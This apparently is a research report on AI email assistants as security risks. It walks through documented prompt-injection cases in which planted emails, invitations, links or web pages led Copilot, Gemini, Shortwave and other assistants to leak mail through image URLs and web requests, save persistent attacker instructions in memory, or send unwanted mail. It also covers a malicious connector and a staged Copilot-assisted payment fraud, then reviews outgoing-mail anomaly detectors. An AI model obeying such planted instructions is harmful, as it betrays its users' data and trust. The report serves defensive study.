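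The second version depended on two settings. Shortwave's web browsing was off by default, and the assistant asked for permission before opening each page unless the user had told it to stop asking. Heinzelmann and Port think users very likely turn on browsing and turn off the permission requests, but they give no usage figures. The attack also required Gmail not to mark the planted email as spam, because Shortwave uses Gmail's spam classification.

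In a further test, the planted email made the assistant save an instruction in its memory, the notes about the user that it consults in every conversation. The assistant then began each new conversation by visiting a web page that the attacker controlled. The attacker could edit the page to give the assistant new instructions without sending another email, and deleting the original email would not have ended the attack.

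Shortwave responded by showing users exactly what the assistant saves to memory and by displaying the full address before a link opens. It also changed the system prompt to warn about hidden instructions. Web browsing became a paid feature, but Heinzelmann and Port did not test it again. The company was still considering their proposals for the page-reading tool when they published.

Attackers can also plant text in a calendar invitation. *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), research on Google's Gemini that Zenity Labs cites from that year's Black Hat security conference, used this method. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming appointments, the text of an invitation led the assistant to do things the user had not requested, such as operating devices in the user's home or opening a web address that carried private data. Google has since added defences against these attacks. Invitations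 are especially convenient for attackers because calendars often add them before the user has responded, and the assistant reads them when asked to list the week's meetings.

### One click on a genuine Microsoft link

In 2026 the security firm Varonis published three attacks on Copilot, called Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. In each, the user clicked a link that opened Copilot with the attacker's request already entered, and Copilot carried it out as if the user had typed it. Searching the mailbox for planted text will find nothing, as when an intruder types into the assistant directly. The link leads to a real Microsoft address, so checking its destination raises no alarm, just as a hijacked assistant's email passes the sender checks.

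Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Copilot sent a first piece of information to the attacker's server in a web request, and the server's reply contained the next question. The attacker could therefore use each answer, such as where the user lived, to choose what to ask next. Copilot's protection against leaks covered only the first request, and the exchange continued after the user had closed the page. Anyone who later examined the link that started the attack could not tell from it what had been taken, because the later questions came from the server. The attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for firms.

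*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) demonstrated an attack using the same kind of link on Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose enterprise search can reach whatever the employee can, including mail, calendar entries and shared files. Copilot searched the user's mailbox and put an email's subject line into the address of a picture. The browser requested the picture before Microsoft's filter had processed the finished answer, and Bing, an approved site, passed the request on to the attacker's server.

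Many services put one-time login codes in email subject lines, so a thief who obtains a code in time may be able to enter another of the employee's accounts. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the weakness critical. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, which also notes no reports of active exploitation.

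Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) examines the consumer version of Copilot again, this time for users who had connected it to other services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Copilot searched the connected mailbox, put the result into a web address and opened that address the way it opens any page a user asks it to summarise. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. The researchers found the weakness by asking Copilot why such an attack could not work and following up on its explanations.

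CoSnitch also included an attack on Copilot's memory. If a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page the attacker had prepared, hidden text on the page could save instructions that stayed active in later conversations. Changing the password or signing out of every device, the usual responses to a compromised account, did not remove these instructions, but the user could delete them in the memory settings.

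### Repairs and the next way out

The EchoLeak researchers, now part of the security company Cato Networks, went back to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reports three new zero-click attacks that turned an incoming email into data theft. The team used AI agents to generate and test the planted text, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. In each attack, Copilot read the email during a normal request, followed its instructions and retrieved confidential information. The attacks differed in how the information left:

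- Copilot put it into the address of a picture, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the information inside a web address. Microsoft's own background software then opened the address while processing the file.
- Copilot ran a program that sent the information out directly, although Microsoft had intended to isolate such programs from the network.

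In the second attack, the data could leave after the conversation had ended, when the employee might have closed Copilot and gone home, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. The researchers also say that an attacker could combine the three ways of getting data out, but they did not demonstrate all three together.

The cases show that a repair can close one path and leave others open. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, but a year later data was again leaving Copilot in the address of a picture, this time through Bing. Microsoft fixed this leak, called SearchLeak, but the Cato team reported another leak through Bing between 29 July and 20 August 2026. The repairs closed the paths that Microsoft knew about, and the published accounts do not establish that the same part of Bing was at fault each time, so it would be wrong to say that the repairs failed. Superhuman reacted much faster,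 disabling the vulnerable features within three days of the first report, but still had to release more repairs in January after PromptArmor found further problems.

Fixing how an assistant handles links, pictures and files limits the damage, but the assistant may still follow an outsider's instructions. Each new ability a vendor adds, such as creating documents or running programs, also gives the assistant another way to leak data. The Cato researchers conclude that as Copilot gains more ways to act, the old weakness "gains more ways out".

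### What a monitor of outgoing mail would have seen

The table sets out the nine cases by the month in which they became public.

| Case | What the user did | What the assistant did | Outgoing channel | Fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Asked an ordinary question | Put internal data into a picture's address | Web request through a Microsoft service | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
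| Gemini invitations, August 2025 | Asked about the calendar | Operated home devices or opened a web address | Web request, in the data theft | Google added defences | None known |
| Shortwave, September 2025 | Clicked a button to sort or search the inbox | Put a private email into a web address | Web request, or a link that the user clicked | Partial; page-reading tool still under review | Not stated |
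| Atlas, December 2025 | Asked for an out-of-office reply | Sent a resignation letter | Email to the chief executive | New model and stronger safeguards | Not stated; OpenAI found the attack itself |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | Asked for a summary of recent mail | Put dozens of emails into a web address | Web request to a Google form | December 2025 and January 2026 | Not stated |
| Reprompt, January 2026 | Clicked a link | Answered questions from the attacker's server | Series of web requests | January 2026 | None known |
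| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Clicked a link | Put an email's subject line into a picture's address | Web request through Bing | By June 2026 | None known |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Clicked a link | Searched connected mail and opened a web address | Web request | August 2026 | None known |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Made an ordinary request | Retrieved confidential data | Web request through Bing, a generated file, or a program | September to November 2026 | None known |

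Atlas is the only product in the table whose demonstration ended with an unwanted email. In the data thefts, the information left through a web request, sometimes by way of a file or a program. Even a perfect detector checking all 200,000 of the example firm's daily messages would have missed every one of these thefts, because there was no outgoing message.

Records of web traffic would have helped in some cases. With Superhuman, the employee's browser made the request, and PromptArmor found the contents of her emails in the browser's network log. With EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser contacted a Microsoft site, which is normal in a firm that uses Microsoft's products, so the firm would have had to inspect the full address to notice the stolen text. In the ReLeak attack that used a file, Microsoft's software contacted the attacker, so the request may not have crossed the firm's network,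 and Microsoft may have held the only useful record.

Even the full address of a visited page may reveal little about the data being sent. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) mentions ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that sent out data one character at a time, using a different prepared address for each character. A filter searching for passwords or account numbers would find only visits to apparently harmless pages. The number of visits might reveal the attack, but counting them requires a different detector from one that reads the text.

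Whether attackers send stolen data by email or web request depends partly on which methods the vendor has already blocked. RBC-Ukraine's *Помилка Microsoft змусила Copilot довіряти хакерам*, which relies on the technology site Ars Technica, reports that a safeguard prevents Copilot from sending email on its own, and that the researchers got around it by hiding the data in an image's web address. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, where most applications could send email without approval, the stolen mail arrived in the attacker's inbox as ordinary email.

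Watching outgoing mail is better suited to detecting fraud and phishing than data theft. An attacker who wants a customer to pay an invoice into the wrong account has to get a believable message to that customer, and the clerk's mailbox is the best place to send it from. But an attacker can steal a forecast through any channel that reaches his server, so a firm worried mainly about leaks would do better to start with the assistant's web access and the way its answers appear on the screen.

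### No failures, no rates

The researchers behind these cases set out to find a weakness and published when they found one. Products that withstood an attack rarely get their own report. Heinzelmann and Port mention a couple of failed attempts before their first success but give no count, and the Cato team's agents may have tried any number of emails before finding three that worked. The cases therefore provide no attack success rate to compare with the laboratory figures. The nine successes also cannot be used to estimate how many other products are vulnerable.

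Several of those who found these weaknesses sell protection against the kind of attack they describe. The vendors confirmed the weaknesses by fixing them, but claims that an attack was invisible or that existing tools could not have stopped it call for more caution, because few outsiders have had the chance to test them.

Claims that nobody exploited a weakness are harder to judge. Varonis saw no evidence of real attacks using CoSnitch, but it also says that the outgoing request looked the same as any other page that Copilot opens. If so, a real attack would have left little evidence. Microsoft was better able to check for attacks using EchoLeak because the data passed through its own service. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) also reports no exploitation outside research. Microsoft's confirmation is stronger evidence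 than a researcher's statement that no victims have come forward, although Microsoft has an interest in finding that no customers were affected.

Microsoft gave the ReLeak attack that used a program an official severity score of 8.6 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the weakness and how much harm could follow, but not how many attacks have occurred. A firm with 5,000 mailboxes can use it to decide which repair is urgent, but not to estimate how many of those mailboxes an attacker is likely to reach this year.

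The published dates show how long some weaknesses stayed open after the vendor learned of them. Reprompt stayed open for 135 days, from 31 August 2025 to 13 January 2026, according to Harper's *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*. CoSnitch stayed open for about eight months, and the ReLeak repairs arrived between four and sixteen weeks after the reports. During these periods, the researchers and Microsoft knew about the problem, but the employees using Copilot did not. Their firms could not install a repair because the faulty software ran on Microsoft's servers. They could only disconnect the assistant or limit what it could reach.

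## Stolen tokens, altered connectors and taken-over accounts

Researchers staged all nine of these attacks on products. Real intruders have reached companies' email without having to deceive a language model. In August 2025, hackers used tokens held by an AI chat agent to copy customer records from hundreds of organisations and to open a few mailboxes. A month later, a developer altered an email connector so that he received a copy of every message it sent.

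### Tokens held by a chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. A company can connect Drift to other services, such as an employee's mailbox or Salesforce, where many firms keep their customer records. Drift then holds OAuth tokens for each service. Some are refresh tokens, which software exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire, so its access can last long after the employee approved it.

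*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's investigation of how intruders used these tokens. The intruders counted the accounts, users and support cases in a customer's Salesforce system, then exported data in bulk. One query could return up to 10,000 support cases. Afterwards they searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to cloud services. The investigators believe the intruders mainly wanted these credentials, which could give them access to other systems.

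The table gives the main dates. Salesloft's confirmation comes from the security firm Field Effect and the rest from Larsen and colleagues.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known use of the tokens against Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | Intruders open email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | Latest known use against Salesforce customers |
| 19 August | Salesloft confirms the breach |
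| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 26 August | Google's investigators publish their findings |
| 28 August | They confirm that the intruders also had tokens for Drift Email |

Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. The 28 August update corrected this, 19 days after the intruders opened the mailboxes. A firm that had connected Drift only to its email and believed the early advice would have had no reason to check for a breach. Google then revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled the connection, which suggests that the 20 August action had not covered those tokens.

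Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* also puts the number in the hundreds. These figures refer to stolen customer records. For email, Larsen and colleagues report only "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts, and say the intruders could not reach mailboxes that a firm had not connected to Drift.

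Larsen and colleagues list traces that customers should look for, but do not explain how the intruders obtained the tokens or what first exposed the intrusion. Some requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and others came from rented cloud servers. One of the intruders' programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which is unusual for a sales chat agent. The intruders deleted the jobs that had run their queries, but the logs remained.

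Field Effect says Google linked the intruders to China, but the advisory by Larsen and colleagues contains no such claim. Field Effect also mentions a separate claim by the extortion group ShinyHunters.

The intruders queried Salesforce directly, and nothing in Google's account suggests that Drift's language model took part. CyberScoop's headline connects the thefts to an AI agent, which is accurate in that the stolen tokens were Drift's. Monitoring outgoing email would probably not have revealed the thefts, since Google describes the intruders reading mail but doesn't mention them sending any.

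### A hidden copy of every message

Companies use Postmark to send automatic email, such as password resets and invoices. Postmark maintains an MCP connector that lets an AI assistant send mail through the service. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that a developer had copied this connector and published it under the name postmark-mcp on npm, a public library from which programmers install software. The first 15 versions worked normally. In version 1.0.16 the developer added one line that put his own address in the Bcc field of every email. Postmark stated that it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its connector on npm.

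Suppose the clerk's assistant had used this connector to send a customer a payment reminder. The model would have produced a correct tool call, with the customer's address, a subject and the text. The connector would then have added the second recipient and passed the message to Postmark, which would have delivered both copies and reported success. The customer would have seen an ordinary reminder, because email hides Bcc recipients from everyone else. The clerk would have noticed nothing even if she had approved each tool call, because the connector changed the message afterwards.

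The extra recipient was visible in other places. A mail service delivers a copy to each recipient, so its delivery log has an entry for the hidden address. Koi advised users to search their email logs for the developer's domain. A programmer could also have found the added line by comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous version. Software that compared the model's tool call with the request that reached Postmark would have found one recipient in the call and two in the request.

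The firm's own mail server was probably the wrong place to look. Messages sent through Postmark leave from Postmark's servers, so they don't have to pass through the system that handles the firm's other 200,000 daily emails, and they may leave no copy in the clerk's Sent Items folder. Koi warns that such connectors bypass email gateways, the systems that inspect mail entering and leaving a firm. Koi sells a product that addresses this problem, but this warning seems right.

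Koi's scanning software had flagged the change in the package's behaviour, and its researchers then read the code. They wrote to the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but existing ones went on copying mail. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the altered version to 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public database of software flaws, followed on 26 September.

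Koi and Postmark both describe a developer who built up trust over 15 versions before he abused it. But according to ThaiCERT, he uploaded the package only on 15 September, two days before he altered it. On that timeline, programmers installed a new package because of its familiar name, more than because it had earned their trust. Postmark's official documentation did not list the package, so they could have caught the problem with a quick check.

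How much mail the developer received is unknown. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in use, and treated these as 300 organisations each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. This gave an estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day, which Koi calls a guess. Using ThaiCERT's count of 1,643 total downloads would hardly change the estimate, since 20% of that is about 330. The other assumptions are weaker, because one organisation can download a package many times, some downloads came before the altered version, and Koi gives no evidence for the 20%. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* also notes that the real scope may have been smaller. Neither Koi nor Postmark names an organisation that lost mail.

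Other connectors have been used in similar attacks, though not involving email. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three altered versions of the MCP connector from Postman, a maker of programming tools unrelated to Postmark, and links them to Shai-Hulud, an attack on many npm packages in November 2025. This was the company's real connector, so checking the publisher's name would not have protected anyone. In June 2026 a fake connector for the database program Postgres appeared on npm. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), it sent details of the user's computer to an outsider as soon as someone installed it, even if the assistant never ran.

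### A staged fraud with Copilot

An intruder who has taken over an employee's account can use her assistant as she would. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* describes a staged attack of this kind, from one employee's mailbox to a diverted payment of $247,500. Barracuda sells email security, and its red team, the employees who play the attacker, carried out every step. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* covers the exercise in connection with the August 2026 Black Hat conference.

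The exercise began with the intruder already in the employee's account. He had Copilot create an inbox rule that moved warnings about unusual sign-ins, which could have exposed him, to the Deleted Items folder. He then asked it about the company's structure and the employee's current conversations, one of which was with the chief executive. Copilot drafted a message to the chief executive in the employee's style, and the intruder added a link disguised as an invoice. The link led through a server that captured the chief executive's session token, the proof that someone has already signed in. With that token, the intruder could enter the chief executive's account despite its extra sign-in check.

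In the chief executive's mailbox, the intruder hid the warnings again and asked Copilot for an overview of recent financial email. Copilot found a $247,500 transfer awaiting final approval. It then drafted a request to the finance team, in the chief executive's tone, to change the recipient's bank details. A forwarding rule hid the team's replies from the chief executive and sent them to the intruder, who could answer any questions himself. Finally, Copilot helped him find the messages about the fraud so he could delete them.

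Barracuda concludes that an assistant makes an intruder faster and more effective without granting new privileges. That is plausible, but the exercise does not measure the difference, because Barracuda gives no times and did not have a second intruder attempt the same fraud without Copilot. Barracuda also does not say whether the people who played the chief executive and the finance team knew about the test. Their trust in the messages is therefore an assumption of the scenario, and a real finance team might have telephoned before changing the bank details.

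Both fraudulent emails in the exercise went from one colleague to another, so a system that inspected only mail leaving the company would have missed the link sent to the chief executive and the request to the finance team. The finance team's replies did leave the company, because the rule forwarded them to an unfamiliar outside address. Barracuda writes that traditional email security had nothing to flag in the request for new bank details, but that its own products detect the inbox rules and block the link.

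Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, demonstrated the idea before this exercise, at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. He showed how someone with access to a compromised account could have Copilot identify the victim's regular contacts and write phishing messages to them in the victim's style.

### Hidden text in real email

Security companies have also found text meant for AI systems in criminals' emails to real people, most of it aimed at the filters that decide whether a message reaches the inbox. Barracuda counted more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden, harmless text, according to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026). In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, the security company Sublime describes emails that concealed an Adidas newsletter or a whole romance novel, apparently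 so that an AI filter would judge the message by the hidden text. One of Sublime's engineers had counted a few dozen different cases in a week but had not seen the trick work.

Some of these emails can be mistaken for attacks on assistants. Certain invisible characters became known as a way to give a model instructions that people can't see. In February 2026, a Microsoft detection rule for these characters suddenly began to find far more of them. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, explain that criminals were using them to disguise words from email filters. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that the messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions to an assistant. The characters split up financial terms, a pattern that accounted for about 96% of the flagged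 volume.

The campaign sent more than 2.3 million emails a day at its peak, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'invisible' Unicode characters to sneak phishing lures into emails*. Most of these were loan spam, so counting every hit as a prompt injection would have greatly overstated the number of attacks on assistants.

Some web pages contain instructions planted for AI agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises studies by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google searched an archive of two to three billion pages a month and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Many other planted instructions were pranks or harmless advice. Some of the malicious ones were meant to steal data or delete files, and Forcepoint found a few designed to make an agent with payment tools send money. Neither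 company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tools were behind them.

The figures for email are vaguer. In *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, written for the security company Darktrace, Addison (2026) says that prompt injection has only a handful of confirmed victims so far. She names none of them, and her two examples are weaknesses that researchers found. Darktrace has seen a 90% rise since late 2025 in the number of customers whose systems show signs of possible attempts. Addison does not give the starting number, so the rise could be from 10 customers to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. She also acknowledges that Darktrace cannot always be certain what a suspicious email was meant to do.

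Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes the closest match to the laboratory attacks. In October 2026 Barracuda reported a phishing campaign in which each email targeted both an employee and her assistant. The employee saw what looked like internal mail with a password-protected attachment, while hidden text told the assistant to present the message as genuine or urgent when it summarised the inbox. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details among the user's urgent tasks. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article mentions no assistant that followed the hidden instructions.

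In both emails the assistant only had to mislead its user, so it needed no permission to send mail. A clerk who believed the false task would change the payment details herself. She would also write any message to the bank or a colleague in her own words and send it at her usual time of day, so software checking her outgoing mail for signs of a hijacked assistant would find none.

### No confirmed case of a hijacked assistant sending mail

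The confirmed incidents involved stolen tokens and altered connectors. Hidden instructions have been found in real email, but none of these accounts documents a case in which they made an employee's assistant send mail. The laboratory trials showed that such an attack is possible, but how often it is tried on real employees is unknown.

The lack of reports is some evidence against large, noisy attacks. If thousands of hijacked assistants were sending phishing mail to customers, many recipients would complain, and security companies that sell protection against prompt injection would be eager to publish the first case. A message that spread from one assistant to the next would be even harder to overlook.

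The lack of public cases is much weaker evidence about attacks on a few chosen employees. A case becomes public only if somebody notices the unwanted email, traces it to the assistant and publishes the finding. Suppose, purely for illustration, that investigators recognise one hijacking in ten and that victims make one in ten of those public. Each real case then has a 1% chance of becoming known. If there had been 100 independent cases, the chance that none became public would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the lack of public cases would be poor evidence against there having been that many. With 1,000 cases the chance would be far below 1%, and the evidence would be good.

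Attackers may also have had little need to plant instructions in emails. A stolen token or password gives them direct access to the mailbox, whereas a planted email works only if the clerk's assistant reads it, follows it and has permission to send mail. Planted emails could become more useful to attackers as more firms let their assistants send mail without approval, so the lack of reported cases so far doesn't reliably predict how common they will be.

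Investigators may have less than a one-in-ten chance of recognising a hijacking. When a customer complains about a false invoice from the clerk's address, the familiar explanation is that someone stole her password, so the firm resets it, warns the customer and closes the case. Unless somebody also checks what her assistant read that morning, the planted email stays in her inbox and the incident is counted as an ordinary account takeover.

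## Spotting unusual outgoing mail

A firm may be able to stop the false invoice before the customer sees it. Software on its mail server can compare each outgoing message with the mail the clerk usually sends, and hold or report any message that doesn't fit. Researchers designed this approach to catch people using stolen accounts and tested it on mail that people had written. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of it on mail sent by AI assistants.

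The closest recent work monitors the behaviour of software agents. *SentinelAgent* (2025) follows an email assistant through steps such as sorting, summarising and replying to messages, and flags departures from the expected pattern. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes looking for sudden bursts and other odd sequences in the messages between agents. Neither method compares an outgoing email with the employee's earlier mail. The older studies show how that comparison works and how often it fails, but their error rates apply to human senders.

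### A profile of one sender

*That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014) proposes IdentityMailer, a system that estimates whether an account's owner really wrote a message. An ordinary filter looks for signs of malice, such as a suspicious link, so it can miss a short request for the latest report that an intruder sends from a manager's account.

IdentityMailer turns each message into a long list of numbers, called features, which describe the sender's habits:

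- **Writing.** The system counts characters, punctuation marks and 344 common words and phrases such as "although" and "in order to". It also measures the length of paragraphs and the richness of the vocabulary, and notes details such as the style of numbered lists.
- **Composition and timing.** These features cover the hour and the day of the week, the websites that the message links to, and whether it has a signature, an attachment or quoted text.
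- **Contacts.** The system records the addresses and domains in the To and Cc fields. It has a separate category for addresses that nobody in the firm has written to before.

To build the clerk's profile, the system takes her past messages and an equal number by other people, mostly her colleagues. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of data, then learns which features distinguish her mail from theirs. If everyone at the firm writes only on weekdays, the fact that a message was sent on a weekday is poor evidence that she wrote it. A phrase she uses often and her colleagues rarely use is much better evidence.

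This comparison also makes imitation harder. An intruder in the clerk's mailbox can see her most common habits, but he can't tell which of them distinguish her from her colleagues without reading much of their mail.

The check takes place before a message leaves:

1. The system calculates the features of the new message and compares them with the profile.
2. If they match, the message goes out.
3. If they don't, the system holds the message and asks the sender to confirm her identity, for example by entering a code that it sends to her phone.
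4. If she enters the right code, the message goes out and the system uses it in the next update of her profile. If she doesn't, the system discards the message and may notify an administrator.

Stringhini and Thonnard put the check on the sender's side because the firm can learn from all the mail the clerk has sent, whereas a customer's server has only the messages she sent to that customer. The firm can also ask her about a message while holding it, which a filter at the receiving end cannot do.

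### How often the profile is wrong

For genuine mail, Stringhini and Thonnard used 126,075 messages from 148 people at the energy company Enron, along with 1,776 emails from other firms. A profile's accuracy depended heavily on how much past mail it was based on.

| Past messages by the user | Genuine messages that triggered a challenge | Other people's messages that the profile rejected |
|---|---|---|
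| 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 90% |
| 8,000 | 1 in 58 | 96% |

These are averages, and people with regular habits did better. Some of them had to confirm only one message in 50 after sending 1,000.

The clerk in the example firm sends 40 messages a day, so she would reach 1,000 messages after 25 working days and would then face more than three challenges a day. If all 5,000 employees had profiles of that quality, the firm's 200,000 daily messages would produce nearly 17,000 challenges, or about one in every 12 messages. Employees would answer these rather than the security team, but Stringhini and Thonnard give one challenge in 30 messages as an example of an acceptable rate.

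Writing style alone worked badly because most email is short. Earlier research had found that identifying an author by style takes about 250 words, and 78% of the Enron messages were shorter than that. Without the features for composition, timing and contacts, the share of genuine messages that triggered a challenge rose to 22% for users with 1,000 past messages.

They then tested the profiles on real attack mail that a security company's filters had missed, including 546 phishing emails aimed at particular firms or people. They put each Enron user's name on each attack email in turn. With 200 past messages, the profiles caught about 80% of the attacks, and with 1,000 they caught about 90%. But the criminals who wrote these emails had never seen the Enron mailboxes, so they could not imitate the supposed senders.

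Stringhini and Thonnard altered the features of the 546 phishing emails to test whether imitating a user's habits would help them evade detection. In the most successful version, each email went out at the user's busiest hour, to her most frequent contact, and used her 20 most common words as often as she did. On average, this got another 8.4% of the emails past the profiles, but the system still blocked about 82% for a user with 1,000 past messages. For 65 of the 148 users, the imitation made the emails easier to catch, probably because many colleagues shared the copied habits.

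### Many recipients and a rare link

Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, built a detector for lateral phishing, in which an intruder uses an employee's genuine account to send phishing mail to colleagues or other contacts. The detector does not need profiles of individual employees. Their data consisted of 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations, all Barracuda customers, sent in 2018.

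They trained the detector on mail from April to June and tested it on 87 million messages from July to October, including mail from 40 organisations that were not in the training data. Stringhini and Thonnard had split their messages at random, so some of their profiles were built from mail newer than the test messages. That tends to make a detector look better than it would in daily use.

The detector uses five features. The table shows how much weight the trained model gave to each.

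| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Popularity of the least popular website that the message links to | 0.42 |
| Number of recipients, including hidden ones | 0.34 |
| Similarity of the recipients to any group that an employee had written to in the past month | 0.17 |
| Presence of any of about 150 phrases common in phishing | 0.06 |
| Number of recent days on which employees had linked to the same site | 0.01 |

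In the test, the detector found 96 of 110 known incidents, or 87.3%. Messages with the same sender and subject count as one incident, so a mass mailing produces one alert. Nobody had reported 49 of the 96 incidents. The detector also raised 316 false alerts according to the results table, or 312 according to the text. In either case, its false-positive rate (the share of legitimate messages it wrongly flags) was less than four per million. By comparison, a profile that challenges one genuine message in 58 has a rate of about 17,000 per million.

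The detector could be this precise because most of the attackers were crude. In the training data, 95% of the hijacked accounts had sent phishing mail to at least 25 people. Of the 180 incidents in the study, only 13 used a topic specific to the recipient or the organisation, and only three addressed recipients by name. Ho and colleagues caution that they learned of attacks from users' reports and their own detectors, both of which are more likely to catch obvious attacks on many people. The detector therefore caught 87.3% of the known attacks, and it may have missed many narrowly targeted ones that nobody recognised.

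An email from the clerk that gives one customer new bank details would look normal on nearly every feature in the table, because it has no link and goes to a single recipient she has written to before. Ho and colleagues designed the detector for malicious links, and among the attacks that users had reported, only 40 emails from 12 accounts contained a fake wire transfer or a malicious attachment. Their detection rate therefore doesn't show how well the detector would catch payment fraud.

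The study also shows why the firm should check internal mail. Of the 101,276 people who received the phishing emails, 41% worked for the same organisation as the owner of the hijacked account.

### One message in six million

The example firm sends 200,000 messages a day, or six million in 30 days. Suppose that one of them comes from a hijacked assistant and that the detector catches it. The precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is then:

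1 / (1 + number of false alerts)

| False-positive rate | False alerts in 30 days | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 500,000 | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 58 | about 103,000 | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 0.02% |
| 4 per million | 24 | 4% |

A detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate mail would still produce 6,000 false alerts for every real one. Raising the detection rate can't solve this, because the table is already based on a detector that catches every attack. For half of the alerts to be real, the firm would need a false-positive rate of one in six million.

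In the test by Ho and colleagues, 23.3% of the alerts were real. This share was higher than in the last row, despite almost the same false-positive rate, because attacks were more frequent. Their detector found about 1.1 incidents per million messages, compared with 0.17 hijacked messages per million in the example. They had also chosen 23 of the 92 organisations because these had reported lateral phishing. Of the 69 picked at random, only ten had an incident in seven months. If the example firm had one hijacked message a year, a detector with four false positives per million messages would raise 292 false alerts for each real one, and only 0.3% of its alerts would be real.

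A precision of 4% may still be good enough. It means about one false alert per working day, and someone on the security team could call the sender each time. The team's workload depends more on the number of alerts than on the precision.

Wu and Guo (2021), in *HOLMES*, show that precision alone is not enough to judge a detector. Their detector compares the headers of each email, such as sender, recipient and subject, with those of the previous 24 hours. At a firm with about 5,000 emails a day, it flagged about 1,000 of them, and about 23% of those were malicious. That precision is practically the same as in the study by Ho and colleagues, but the detector flagged one in five emails. Most of the other flagged emails were spam, and the examples Wu and Guo discuss are incoming mail. An employee's outgoing mail contains little spam, so most alerts there would probably be for legitimate messages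 to new people.

### What reviewers can handle

*Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekly search at the insurer Sun Life for employees who had sent company data to their own private addresses. One analyst spent about two working days a week filtering roughly 10,000 emails and reviewing more than 1,000. At that pace, 6,000 false alerts would take about 12 working days a month to review, while 24 would take less than an hour.

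That estimate covers only the first review. For privacy reasons, the analyst saw the subject line, attachment names and some facts about the sender, but not the message itself. A second team with higher clearance read the contents of suspicious emails and sometimes spoke to the sender's manager, which took much longer. Only 4% of the emails flagged by an earlier automatic system at the company were real anomalies. Chung and colleagues suspect that bad training labels and the rarity of real cases caused this poor performance.

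Researchers tried to improve anomaly detection with active learning, in which analysts label the emails that a model selects as most useful for its training. All ten qualified analysts took part. In the first trial, models trained by a single analyst scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a model trained by five analysts together scored 0.72. The shared model treated an email as an anomaly if two of the five analysts labeled it as one. The five agreed with each other less as the trial went on. In a second trial, analysts who felt more confident tended to give less accurate labels.

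Adding reviewers therefore helps less than giving them more information. The Sun Life analysts had difficulty even though an employee who mails files to herself leaves an obvious clue, an outside address that resembles her name. A false invoice from a hijacked assistant has no such clue in its subject line. A reviewer would have to read the message, and even then could not tell whether the clerk had asked the assistant to send it.

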